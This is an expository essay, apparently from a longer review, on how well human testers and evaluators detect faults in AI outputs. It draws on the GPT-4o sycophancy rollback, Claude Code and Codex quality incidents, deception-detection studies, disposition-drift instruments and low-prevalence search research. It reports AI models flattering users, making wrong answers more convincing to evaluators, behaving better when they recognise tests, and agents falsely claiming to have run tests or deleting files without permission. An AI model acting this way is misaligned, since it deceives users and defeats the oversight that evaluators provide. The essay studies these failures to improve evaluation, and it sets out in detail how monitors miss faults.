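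Familiarity can also make false statements harder to notice. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* cites research showing that people find repeated claims easier to take in and tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth. An evaluator who practises on hundreds of replies containing the same mistake, without being given the correct answers, might therefore become less likely to question it.

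A good training experiment would need false statements to compare with true ones. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of how web search results affect people's ability to detect hallucinations, used suitable material. A model wrote a genuine answer of two or three sentences, then a version with a small but important change and another with a larger distortion, keeping both believable. Trainers could show people such answers, tell them after each judgement whether they were right, and then test them on new topics. Improvement on the new topics would suggest that people had learned a more general cue, not just facts about the topics they practised on.

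However, that general cue might have nothing to do with falsehood. The false answers in this material are rewritten versions of the true ones, and the rewriting might leave traces in the style. Learners could become good at spotting rewritten answers and still miss a hallucination that a model produced by itself. The final test should therefore include natural errors that researchers have confirmed by checking the facts.

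Deliberate deception is harder still to detect, because the deceiver can remove the signs that people look for. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) used 243 true and 262 invented stories that people told about their own lives. Some participants judged freely whether a story was deceptive. Others judged only how detailed it was, since true stories tend to contain more detail. When a language model rewrote the invented stories to convince human readers, neither method distinguished them from the true ones (Cohen's *d* of −0.07 and −0.04).

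The rule did work slightly when the model had rewritten the stories to deceive a computer program instead. Judgements based on detail gave *d* values of 0.30 and 0.36, or about 56% and 57% correct on a balanced test. A single cue can therefore be useful as long as the deceiver isn't trying to fake it. The model was rewriting people's lies, not hiding its own aims, but a model trying to deceive evaluators could presumably add detail too. Teaching evaluators to trust detailed accounts might then make them easier to fool.

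## Testers' impressions in model releases

Pre-release testers judge a model's behaviour over many conversations, without an answer key. In the best-known case, some testers felt uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI's measurements looked good and the company released the update in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of its models at the time. Offline evaluations covered a model's personality and its answers to prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at how they rated it and how much they used it.

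OpenAI's experts also spent a lot of time talking to each new model, which the company informally called a "vibe check". They considered whether its replies felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec thoroughly, but OpenAI writes that their work also involved "judgment and taste". A vibe check therefore relies partly on perceptual judgement, though it takes much longer than a glance.

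The April update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

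Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company gave more weight to users' positive response.

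The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional trial phase before some releases, and publish fuller release notes. It did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch.

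Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers the biggest mistake to be trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is fair criticism of this launch, but always siding with uneasy testers would be wise only if their unease usually indicated a real problem.

The A/B test also measured impressions, since users who pressed thumbs-up were reacting to how a reply felt. OpenAI was therefore partly choosing between users' impressions and experts' impressions. The experts may have done better because they judged the model against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, while users only decided whether they liked a reply.

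### Noticing a fault and identifying it

Testers can notice that something is wrong without identifying what it is. OpenAI says this happened with GPT-4o, which testers described as "slightly off". Staff can design a test for a fault once somebody has named it, but "slightly off" doesn't suggest any particular test. If a tester had complained of flattery, for example, staff could have described a foolish business plan to the old and new versions and compared their replies.

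News reports suggest that some staff did identify the fault. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times, reports that the vibe check was the job of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said they had found the new version, known internally as HH, to be off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The news site The Decoder, summarising the same events, adds that the team warned against the release and that management approved it to prioritise engagement.

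These reports are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, though the company may not have counted a Slack discussion as part of its hands-on testing. If the reports are accurate, the case is weaker evidence that unexplained feelings are valuable, because the company overruled a specific warning.

The Decoder also notes that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had its own problems with sycophancy. Testers may have grown used to that version's flattery and noticed only that the new one was worse.

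The goblin habit was easier to identify than flattery because a single odd word revealed it. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Google engineer spotted it in April 2026 in code comments and variable names written by OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

### Faults that users noticed and tests missed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two accounts of faults that users noticed before the company could reproduce them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the models. From 5 August 2025, one sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Later that month, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third could stop a model from choosing the most probable next word.

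Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, that it had found the causes. Its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user who watches the model work may notice a mistake even if the final answer is correct.

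The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. At the initial rate, a person who sent 50 requests would have had about a 33% chance of encountering the bug if it had affected requests at random. But the system tended to keep sending the same person's follow-up requests to the wrong server. Some people therefore had repeated trouble while others had none, and their contradictory reports could all have been accurate.

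The same bug could help Anthropic measure how well users notice faults, because the company could work out which requests were misrouted and the users didn't know. If users gave a thumbs-down to 6% of the misrouted replies and 4% of the others, for example, those would be the hit rate and false-alarm rate, giving a d′ of about 0.2. The published account does not include this comparison, which staff could make without reading anyone's private conversations.

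Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning, and users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. They were right, but Anthropic's tests had already found slightly lower performance, which the company had accepted to make the tool faster. Anthropic had also announced the change inside the product, so some users may have noticed a decline because they were expecting one.

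The second change contained a bug. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning for the rest of that session. Users accurately complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use had all missed the bug. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

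The third change was an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, performance on one of them dropped by 3%.

Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find these faults. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* describes an especially thorough report by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 files from Claude Code sessions. She turned a widespread feeling that Claude had become "dumber" into measurements that other people could check. However, someone who already suspects a decline may notice the measures that support the suspicion and overlook the rest. Choosing the measures on one set of sessions and testing them on another would be safer.

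### Complaints that measurement did not confirm

Codex users also complained that their tool was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated and found no conclusive large issue that would explain a consistent decline. The team did find smaller problems, along with shifts in behaviour that new features had partly encouraged.

The users may still have been right. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch says he found a root cause in January 2026, more than two months after the investigation, and traced it to a security measure that first reached users on 1 October 2025. This is his own account, and one fault need not explain every complaint. But it is a reason not to count a complaint as a false alarm just because an investigation failed to confirm it. Similarly, Anthropic suspected that its third bug of August 2025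 had affected some requests to Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the problem on that model but reversed the change anyway.

Some complaints are too vague to test. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, some people say the tool keeps hanging, one objects to what the models refuse to do, and another thinks it was better in preview. One person is glad not to be the only one experiencing the decline. These posts describe different problems rather than a single fault, and because people read one another's complaints, their reports are not independent.

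A blind comparison could separate some of these possibilities. Experimenters would show users unlabelled replies from the old and new versions in random order and ask which were worse. If users could not tell the versions apart, their earlier complaints might have come from harder tasks, faded novelty or the influence of other people.

But a small blind comparison would easily miss a rare fault. If a bug affected 0.8% of requests at random, a sample of 20 replies would contain a faulty one only about 15% of the time. The experimenters would also need to reproduce the conditions in which people normally use the tool. A test with short, fresh sessions would never have triggered the bug that made Claude forgetful.

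### Why there is no record of false alarms

None of these cases shows how often testers' impressions are right. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but doesn't say how testers felt about the others. If they always felt a new version was slightly off, their unease in April didn't indicate a problem with that update.

Companies have good reason to investigate a failure publicly, but little reason to publish testers' doubts that turned out to be unfounded. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, 10 of them faulty, and publishes accounts of only those 10. The table compares a skilled group of testers with a group that objects to 70% of updates at random.

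| | Faulty, testers uneasy | Faulty, testers content | Sound, testers uneasy | Sound, testers content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled testers | 7 | 3 | 18 | 72 |
| Random objectors | 7 | 3 | 63 | 27 |

The published accounts would be the same for both groups: each would report seven failures that testers had sensed in advance, but not the false alarms. Even seven might be too many, because after a failure people may remember a mild doubt as a warning.

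The number of testers also matters. If each of ten testers independently has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a sound model, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. OpenAI's report that "some" testers felt something was off is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many testers there were and how many raised doubts about earlier models.

A company that acts on testers' impressions may not find out whether they were right. If it holds back a model because the model feels wrong to testers, the public never uses it, so there is no evidence from public use to check those impressions against.

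### What a log of impressions would have to record

To measure the skill, a company would have to record testers' impressions before anyone knew how a release had turned out. Every tester would need to give a verdict on every version, even if it was "nothing seems wrong", because the company could not tell from a log of suspicions alone how often testers missed faults. Each verdict would need to include the date, the exact version and settings, and the tester's estimate of the probability that the version was faulty.

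The entry should also include the conversation that prompted the impression, with the troubling words marked, and the tester's best guess at the fault. Organisers could then score separately whether testers noticed a fault and whether they identified it correctly. A tester who sensed a fault but mistook flattery for coldness would get credit only for noticing.

What testers have heard may also influence their verdicts, so the log should record whether they had seen test results, announcements or other people's opinions. Ideally they would write down their verdicts before discussing them. Somebody who had not seen the verdicts would later decide whether each version was faulty, using a standard and a deadline set in advance. The organisers would need to investigate versions that nobody suspected as thoroughly as the others, including versions that the company never released.

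Even a careful log of only major releases would grow slowly. At five releases a year, with one in ten faulty, a company would need 40 years to collect 20 faulty ones. It could learn faster by mixing in test versions with planted faults. It could also give testers an unchanged model under a new name to find out how often they wrongly sense a change.

### Making impressions explicit

Researchers have tried to turn impressions of a model into something others can examine. Besides their survey, Itzhak and colleagues analysed 40 public comparisons of models, from sources such as blogs, Reddit threads and YouTube reviews. They found that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. For example, one user may set a vague task and judge the answer by its clarity, while another gives strict instructions and judges the answer by how well it fits their work.

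Itzhak and colleagues then partly automated the process for short programming tasks. Their system takes a description of a user, rewrites standard test problems to suit that person, and has AI judges compare two models' answers from that person's point of view. If only one answer is correct, it wins. Judging as an imaginary beginner, the AI judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the personalised ones. The figure was 8% when the problems were reworded neutrally, so rewording alone doesn't explain the difference.

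The method shows that the better model depends on the user and the task, which a single benchmark score does not show. But much of the effect may come from telling a model more precisely what the user wants. The AI judges agreed well with people about answers to the original problems but less well on a small sample of personalised ones, and the researchers call the results from that sample inconclusive.

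More importantly for spotting anomalies, the system scores answers on qualities listed in advance. The experiments left out stability and safety and used only single questions with single answers, so they could not have detected a model that became more flattering over a long conversation. The method is better at explaining why people prefer one model to another than why they feel that a familiar model has gone wrong.

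An earlier system, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), searches for the relevant qualities automatically. It defines a "vibe" as a perceptible way in which two texts can differ, such as how formal or friendly they are. An AI model reads pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes vibes on which they differ. Two AI judges then decide which answer in each pair is higher on each vibe. The system looks for more vibes in the pairs where the existing ones fail to show which model wrote which answer.

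The system keeps a vibe only if the judges agree on it to some extent (κ of at least 0.2) and it distinguishes the models consistently enough. To measure consistency, the system scores each pair of answers 1 if model A's is higher on the vibe, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if neither is, then discards vibes whose average score is below 0.05. In a comparison of Llama-3-70b with other leading models, the remaining vibes could be used to identify which model wrote which answer 80% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.2, and to predict which answer people preferred 61% of the time.

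This turns a general feeling about a model's style into named differences that anyone can count, but it misses rare faults. If one model mentioned goblins in 2% of its answers and the other never did, the average would be only 0.02, and the system would discard the difference. People who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones had also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and interpreted questions too literally, but the system missed both faults. Dunlap and colleagues think the AI model that proposed the vibes may have missed these because they are its own weaknesses.

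The system also cannot determine whether a difference is a fault. It might have detected that the new GPT-4o was more flattering than the old one and that users preferred the flattering answers, but someone would still have had to decide that flattery was bad.

The newest of these methods tests whether a model's behaviour has really changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) defines a disposition as a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. The instrument gives two versions of a model the same questions, and an AI classifier labels each answer by whether it shows the desired tendency. For two of the three dispositions in the main experiments, Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings.

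To measure how much results vary by chance, Kaplan asked each version every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest, which measures whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task needs. Kaplan also trained models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers, to check that the instrument detected real changes and to estimate the smallest change it would usually detect. On self-interest, this minimum was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models that varied more.

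The instrument can therefore put an upper limit on the size of a missed change, which a tester's "nothing seems wrong" cannot. But the result depends on the model's settings. In one case, three-quarters of the medical answers in a model's training were harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it gave the desired answer on self-interest only 1.2 points less often than a version trained entirely on correct advice. With its reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. Human testers who tried the model only in its usual mode would probably have noticed nothing either.

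The instrument also tests only for changes somebody has thought to ask about. In a preliminary run, self-interested behaviour increased sharply but an overall score across seven dispositions did not clearly change, so adding more questions and averaging the results would not be enough. Kaplan tested two small models whose behaviour he had deliberately changed, not updates released by companies. The questions also looked like tests, and a model that recognised them might behave better than usual. A tester's ordinary conversation may be harder to recognise as a test.

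The preliminary run tested for sycophancy by checking whether a model stuck to a correct answer when the user disagreed. The main experiments did not test for sycophancy. A model could do well on the preliminary measure and still praise every bad idea a user brought to it.

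## When the skill fails to carry over

An evaluator who does well in training may do worse on another kind of text, on a newer model's outputs, or in routine work where anomalies are rare. In each case, it matters whether the evaluator's sensitivity (d′) has fallen or only the criterion has shifted, because a shifted criterion is much easier to correct.

### New genres

Most experiments on recognising AI-written text use only one genre, as Milička and colleagues point out. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) used ten. Its 214 participants judged 500 texts, half written by people and half by language models. After the researchers removed low-quality answers, 7,943 judgements remained, about 59% of them correct. An unbiased reader with that accuracy has a d′ of about 0.46.

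Participants found factual texts and texts with a set structure easier to identify than complex genres, and some models' texts easier than others. If the researchers divided the texts evenly, each genre had only about 50, so a few untypical texts could have shifted its score. Because the study measured people's existing ability, it shows that genres differ in difficulty, but not that a skill learned on one genre fails on another. Practice during the study had a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%, which Kalashnikova and colleagues call practically negligible.

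Two automated detectors got 88% right, so the texts did contain signs that most people missed. Participants could choose descriptions to justify their verdicts, and they tended to call a text AI-generated when they described it as monotonous or incoherent. But choosing descriptions had very little effect on accuracy. Some participants may have decided first and then picked a description to match.

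Accuracy can be higher in a single genre. Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) describes an online test that uses only reviews. The average score by 20 July 2026 was 9.71 out of 15, about 65%. The readers and models differed from those in TURING, so genre may not explain the higher score. Even so, a team that tested its evaluators only on reviews and found 65% accuracy would have no grounds for expecting the same accuracy in other genres.

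### New generators

No published experiment seems to train people on one generator's output and then test them on another's. The closest case is a reader in Russell and colleagues' study who did very well on GPT-4o and Claude but missed nearly all of o1-Pro's articles. That reader had learned from experience rather than a course, and four other readers coped with the same change.

*SciFigDetect* (2026) trained each software detector on scientific figures from one image generator, either Nano Banana or GPT, then tested it on figures from both. The table gives the detectors' average accuracy.

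| | Tested on Nano Banana | Tested on GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Nano Banana | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| Trained on GPT | 26.1% | 87.5% |

Testing in both directions shows whether detectors fail because their skill doesn't transfer or because the figures are hard to recognise. Detectors trained on GPT's figures recognised them well, so difficulty alone can't explain why other detectors did badly on them. An experiment with people would need the same design. People might transfer the skill better than software because they know what a figure is supposed to explain, but this is a guess.

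It is hard to predict which new generators' images will be difficult to detect. *REALIS* (2026), a set of images for testing detectors, includes pictures from Playground v2.5, which the detectors had not seen in training. These were easier to detect than pictures from several generators that were used in training. Most detectors failed on pictures from two other generators, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo. Generators that shared a component differed in how easy they were to detect, and a faster version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 was easier to detect than the standard one. A team therefore can't assume that evaluators who can judge one model's outputs can also judge those of closely related models.

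A detector can fail without losing sensitivity, as one result from *REALIS* shows. On images from a variant of the FLUX generator, the detector DMID had an AUC of about 0.92, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2. Yet at its usual threshold it flagged only 35% of the AI-made images. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a threshold halfway between the two kinds of image would have caught about 84%, with false alarms on about 16% of real photographs. An evaluator's hit rate on a new model could also fall because of a poorly placed threshold.

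### New tasks

Radiologists spend years searching images for small abnormalities, but this skill may not carry over to other kinds of visual search. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski (1998) asked radiologists and laypeople to find hidden targets in one of two crowded pictures and tracked their eye movements. The radiologists were not significantly more accurate, and on average they searched for longer and took longer to first look at the targets.

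Both groups looked longer at targets they failed to report than at places with no target, but they dismissed those targets or did not recognise them. Evaluators who pause over a sentence and move on may be making the same mistake, and a record of where they paused could show them what to reread.

*Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners* reviews attempts to train medical students by having them look at art. It concludes that experts' skill in observing generally does not extend to images outside their field. One exception is that radiologists are better at finding small, faint dots in artificial X-ray images, a task much closer to their daily work than searching a crowded picture.

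Learning can fail to transfer even when the images look alike. In *Statistical learning of anomalous regions in complex faux X-ray images*, people looked for targets that appeared more often in one region of a mock X-ray. They learned to search that region first without being told to, and kept doing so after the targets became equally likely everywhere. But the habit did not carry over between two tasks, picking a target out of background noise and telling it apart from other clearly visible shapes. An evaluator who learned that a model's mistakes usually come near the end of its replies might keep looking there after an update moved them.

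The experiment with StyleGAN3 faces was more encouraging because training on single faces also helped people choose between two. But those tasks are much more alike than recognising AI prose and recognising dangerous advice. A laboratory that recruits people for their skill at spotting AI text should test them on unsafe outputs before relying on them for safety work.

### Rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this with simulated airport baggage screening in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

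Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied expert readers of mammograms in their ordinary clinical work. WBUR (2011) reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of test cases during clinical work, where cancer was rare. They missed 12% when they read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one sitting. The researchers had included many difficult cases, so 30% is not the radiologists' usual error rate.

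When targets are rare, people are less willing to report one, but they are not clearly worse at telling targets from non-targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which targets appeared in 1–30% of trials and one in which they appeared in 40–60%. People's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while the difference in sensitivity was small and could have been due to chance. The true average shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

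This shift is a problem mainly where a missed fault costs much more than an unnecessary check, as it usually does in cancer screening.

Some of the misses may be slips of the finger. Fleck (2007) reports that people who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and often know that they have just missed one. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An "undo" button would therefore be useful in any labelling tool, and easy to add. But slips are less likely to explain missed cancers, since a radiologist has time to reconsider before finishing a report.

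#### How feedback changes the criterion

The feedback that teaches people to recognise faults can also make them miss more when faults are rare, because someone who hears "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times learns to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion (how readily people report a fault) was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.08 to 1.86, and comes mostly from comparing different studies rather than people assigned at random.

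Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite error. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Harmfulness is also a matter of degree, so evaluators who see fewer and fewer dangerous replies might start flagging milder ones. They would then report a steady rate of harm even though the model was becoming safer.

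This is not certain to happen. Caruso and colleagues review more recent experiments on recognising cancerous blood cells and noticing road hazards, in which withholding feedback kept people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them more lenient. A laboratory could find out by showing its evaluators the same borderline replies every month and checking whether their verdicts drift.

#### Bursts and planted targets

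Rare-target misses are hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group of researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It interrupted long stretches of trials that had few targets and no feedback with occasional bursts that had many targets and feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly made people more willing to report a target.

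Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested professional screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

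Organisers can also scatter known targets through the ordinary work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls. One condition had 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, and added 50 "probe" trials that always contained one and were each followed by feedback. With the probes, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. A burst of trials with frequent targets worked about equally well. A further experiment suggested that probes help by making targets seem more common. Targets were in fact more common with the probes included, appearing in a quarter of all trials.

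When students had to look for both Ts and Os but every probe contained a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. In another experiment, 80% of probes contained one letter and 20% the other. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter more common in the probes, which explains the narrow benefit, and did not inspect more items overall. Planting flattering replies in an evaluator's queue might therefore help the evaluator notice flattery, but not faults that nobody thought to plant.

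Becker and colleagues found no extra false alarms with probes, and take this as evidence that probes improved the students' ability to find targets rather than making them readier to report one. But false alarms were so rare that an increase would have been hard to detect. In the eye-tracking experiment, students found 68% of targets without probes and 76% with them. If probes had only made them readier to report a target, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to just 1.8%. That rise would still mean about 80 extra false alarms for every 10,000 normal outputs.

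Planted cases may also be no better than simpler precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Researchers have also reduced misses by giving false feedback. In one study that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses. An AI laboratory that did this would teach evaluators wrong answers, and they might stop trusting the feedback.

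Teaching people to recognise normal items might help more with faults that nobody can predict. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* taught novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted item instead of weapons, and they could then search bags effectively. This approach may be harder to apply to chatbots, which can write about anything, than to luggage, which holds a limited range of things.

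Even if faults are fairly common overall, each kind may be extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. A test that reports one hit rate for all faults would hide poor detection of the rare kinds, because the most common kinds would dominate the average.

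### New evaluators

An excellent evaluator may not be able to teach others just by writing down the rules they use. In the letter-string experiment where researchers applied volunteers' written rules mechanically, the rules achieved only about a quarter of the volunteers' advantage over guessing. Questioning the evaluator closely about particular cases, as with the neonatal nurses, may bring out more of what they know.

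Nobody seems to have tested whether one person's written guide helps another person judge AI outputs. A team could measure how much of the gap between newcomers and the expert who wrote the guide closes after they read it. If newcomers have a d′ of 0.4 before reading and 1.0 after, and the expert has a d′ of 2.0, they have closed 0.6 of a gap of 1.6, or 38%. The team could test whether the guide is better than practice by having a second group of newcomers practise for as long as the first group reads.

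Aptitude may limit what newcomers can learn, but the evidence is thin. The mammogram study divided only 15 trainees into learners and non-learners. In TURING, participants' personal characteristics affected their accuracy, although age did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* finds that people differ predictably in how well they find rare targets. None of these findings shows that people with low scores can't improve.

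Professional experience does little to stop people missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted, and the security professionals in *When experience does not promote expertise* also failed to detect rare fake IDs. Experience can, however, affect which targets people miss. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) tested radiologists and novices on three kinds of lesion, which appeared in between 2% and 40% of images. Novices missed all three about equally often, while radiologists missed more of the most common kind. The novices also became more sensitive after the first session, largely because they raised fewer false alarms, while the radiologists' sensitivity did not change.

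An evaluator's fluency probably matters more for judging text than for judging images. Evaluators need to know what ordinary writing in a language looks like to notice when a reply departs from it, and a less fluent reader may mistake an unfamiliar idiom for a fault. Milička and colleagues tested only native speakers of Czech, so their results can't show how much fluency contributes. The simplest check would be to give native and fluent non-native readers the same replies and compare their hits and false alarms.

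### Outputs shaped by approval

In 2024, researchers found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them. It is still unclear how well evaluators with training would resist this, or whether learning to recognise one model's convincing errors would help them recognise the next model's.

The problem can arise even if evaluators lose none of their skill. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 plainly wrong and 50 plausible. Evaluators catch 90% of the plainly wrong answers and 20% of the plausible ones, or 55 in total. If the model is then trained to stop giving those 55 answers, 5 plainly wrong and 40 plausible ones remain. At the same rates, the evaluators will catch 12 or 13 of these 45, so their hit rate falls from 55% to 28%.

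Wrong answers have fallen by only 55%, but the wrong answers they flag have fallen by 77%, so a developer who counts flags would overestimate the improvement. Real training changes a model less neatly than this, and it may also teach the model to make plainly wrong answers more plausible, which would lower the hit rate further.

Keeping some evaluators' verdicts out of training would help only if those evaluators notice different things, since a held-out group with the same tastes would find the same answers convincing. A better check is to use questions with known answers, such as calculations or programs that either run or fail, and compare the share of the model's errors that evaluators catch before and after training. This would not work for advice about a user's personal life, where a pleasing answer may be wrong in ways that nobody can verify.

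### Long agent runs

No experiment seems to have tested whether people can judge the full record of an AI agent's task at a glance. Nobody can take in a 300-page record in one look, so a quick judgement would have to rest on a sample of pages, a glance at each page, or a summary.

Reading a random sample of pages works only if the fault is spread through the agent's run. If an agent does something dangerous on one page out of 300, a person who reads ten random pages has about a 3% chance of seeing it. If the agent shows the same fault on 30 pages, such as repeatedly claiming to have run tests that it skipped, the chance is about 65%. Radiologists seem to pick up a diffuse signal in mammograms, but a single unauthorised payment leaves no trace on the other pages.

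Glancing at every page causes too many false alarms. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of normal pages and the errors are independent, 95% of sound runs will contain at least one flagged page. To reduce that to 20% or less, the evaluator would have to flag fewer than one normal page in 1,000. At that rate, an evaluator with a d′ of 1.37 per page would catch only about 3.5% of faulty pages.

Some faults can't be seen on any single page of a transcript. An agent may learn on page 12 that it needs a manager's permission to delete files, then delete them on page 200 without asking. Each page looks normal on its own, so a reader will notice the fault only if they remember page 12 when they reach page 200.

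Runs also contain many harmless mistakes, such as mistyped commands, and these may draw attention away from rare serious ones. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people searched continuously for two kinds of target. They missed more of whichever kind was rarer, even though the overall rate of targets stayed the same. Adding less important targets was therefore not a good way to help people notice the rare ones. A reader who keeps noticing failed commands may stay alert and still overlook a breach of the agent's instructions.

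A glance might be more useful for choosing which runs to read. Software could display each run as a timeline of the agent's actions, so a person could notice an odd pattern, such as hundreds of login attempts. Judging timelines would be a different skill from judging text, and evaluators would have to learn what normal timelines look like. They would also miss any fault that the display leaves out.

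### Tests for an evaluation team

Most of the evidence comes from other fields, so a team would need to run its own tests, each comparing sensitivity and criterion separately.

| What changes | Evidence | Field | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Accuracy varied across ten genres (Kalashnikova and colleagues) | AI-made text, provenance only | Train on one genre, then test on that genre and several others |
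| Generator | Detectors trained on one generator did badly on another (*SciFigDetect*) | AI-made images, judged by software | Train half the team on model A and half on model B, then test everyone on both |
| Task | Radiologists were no better at ordinary picture search (Nodine and Krupinski) | Radiology | Give the same people a provenance test and a safety test and see whether the scores go together |
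| Rarity of faults | People became stricter, with no clear change in sensitivity (Caruso and colleagues) | Visual search | Present faults at 50% and at 2%, with and without feedback |
| Evaluator | Written rules captured about a quarter of the learners' advantage | Letter-string experiments | Give newcomers an expert's guide or equal practice, then test both groups on new outputs |
| Training on approval | Wrong answers can become more convincing | AI-written answers | Compare hit rates on verifiable errors before and after the model's training |
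| Length | People missed the rarer kind of target in continuous search (*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*) | Visual search, not agent runs | Plant single-page and spread-out faults in runs, then compare sampling with full reading |
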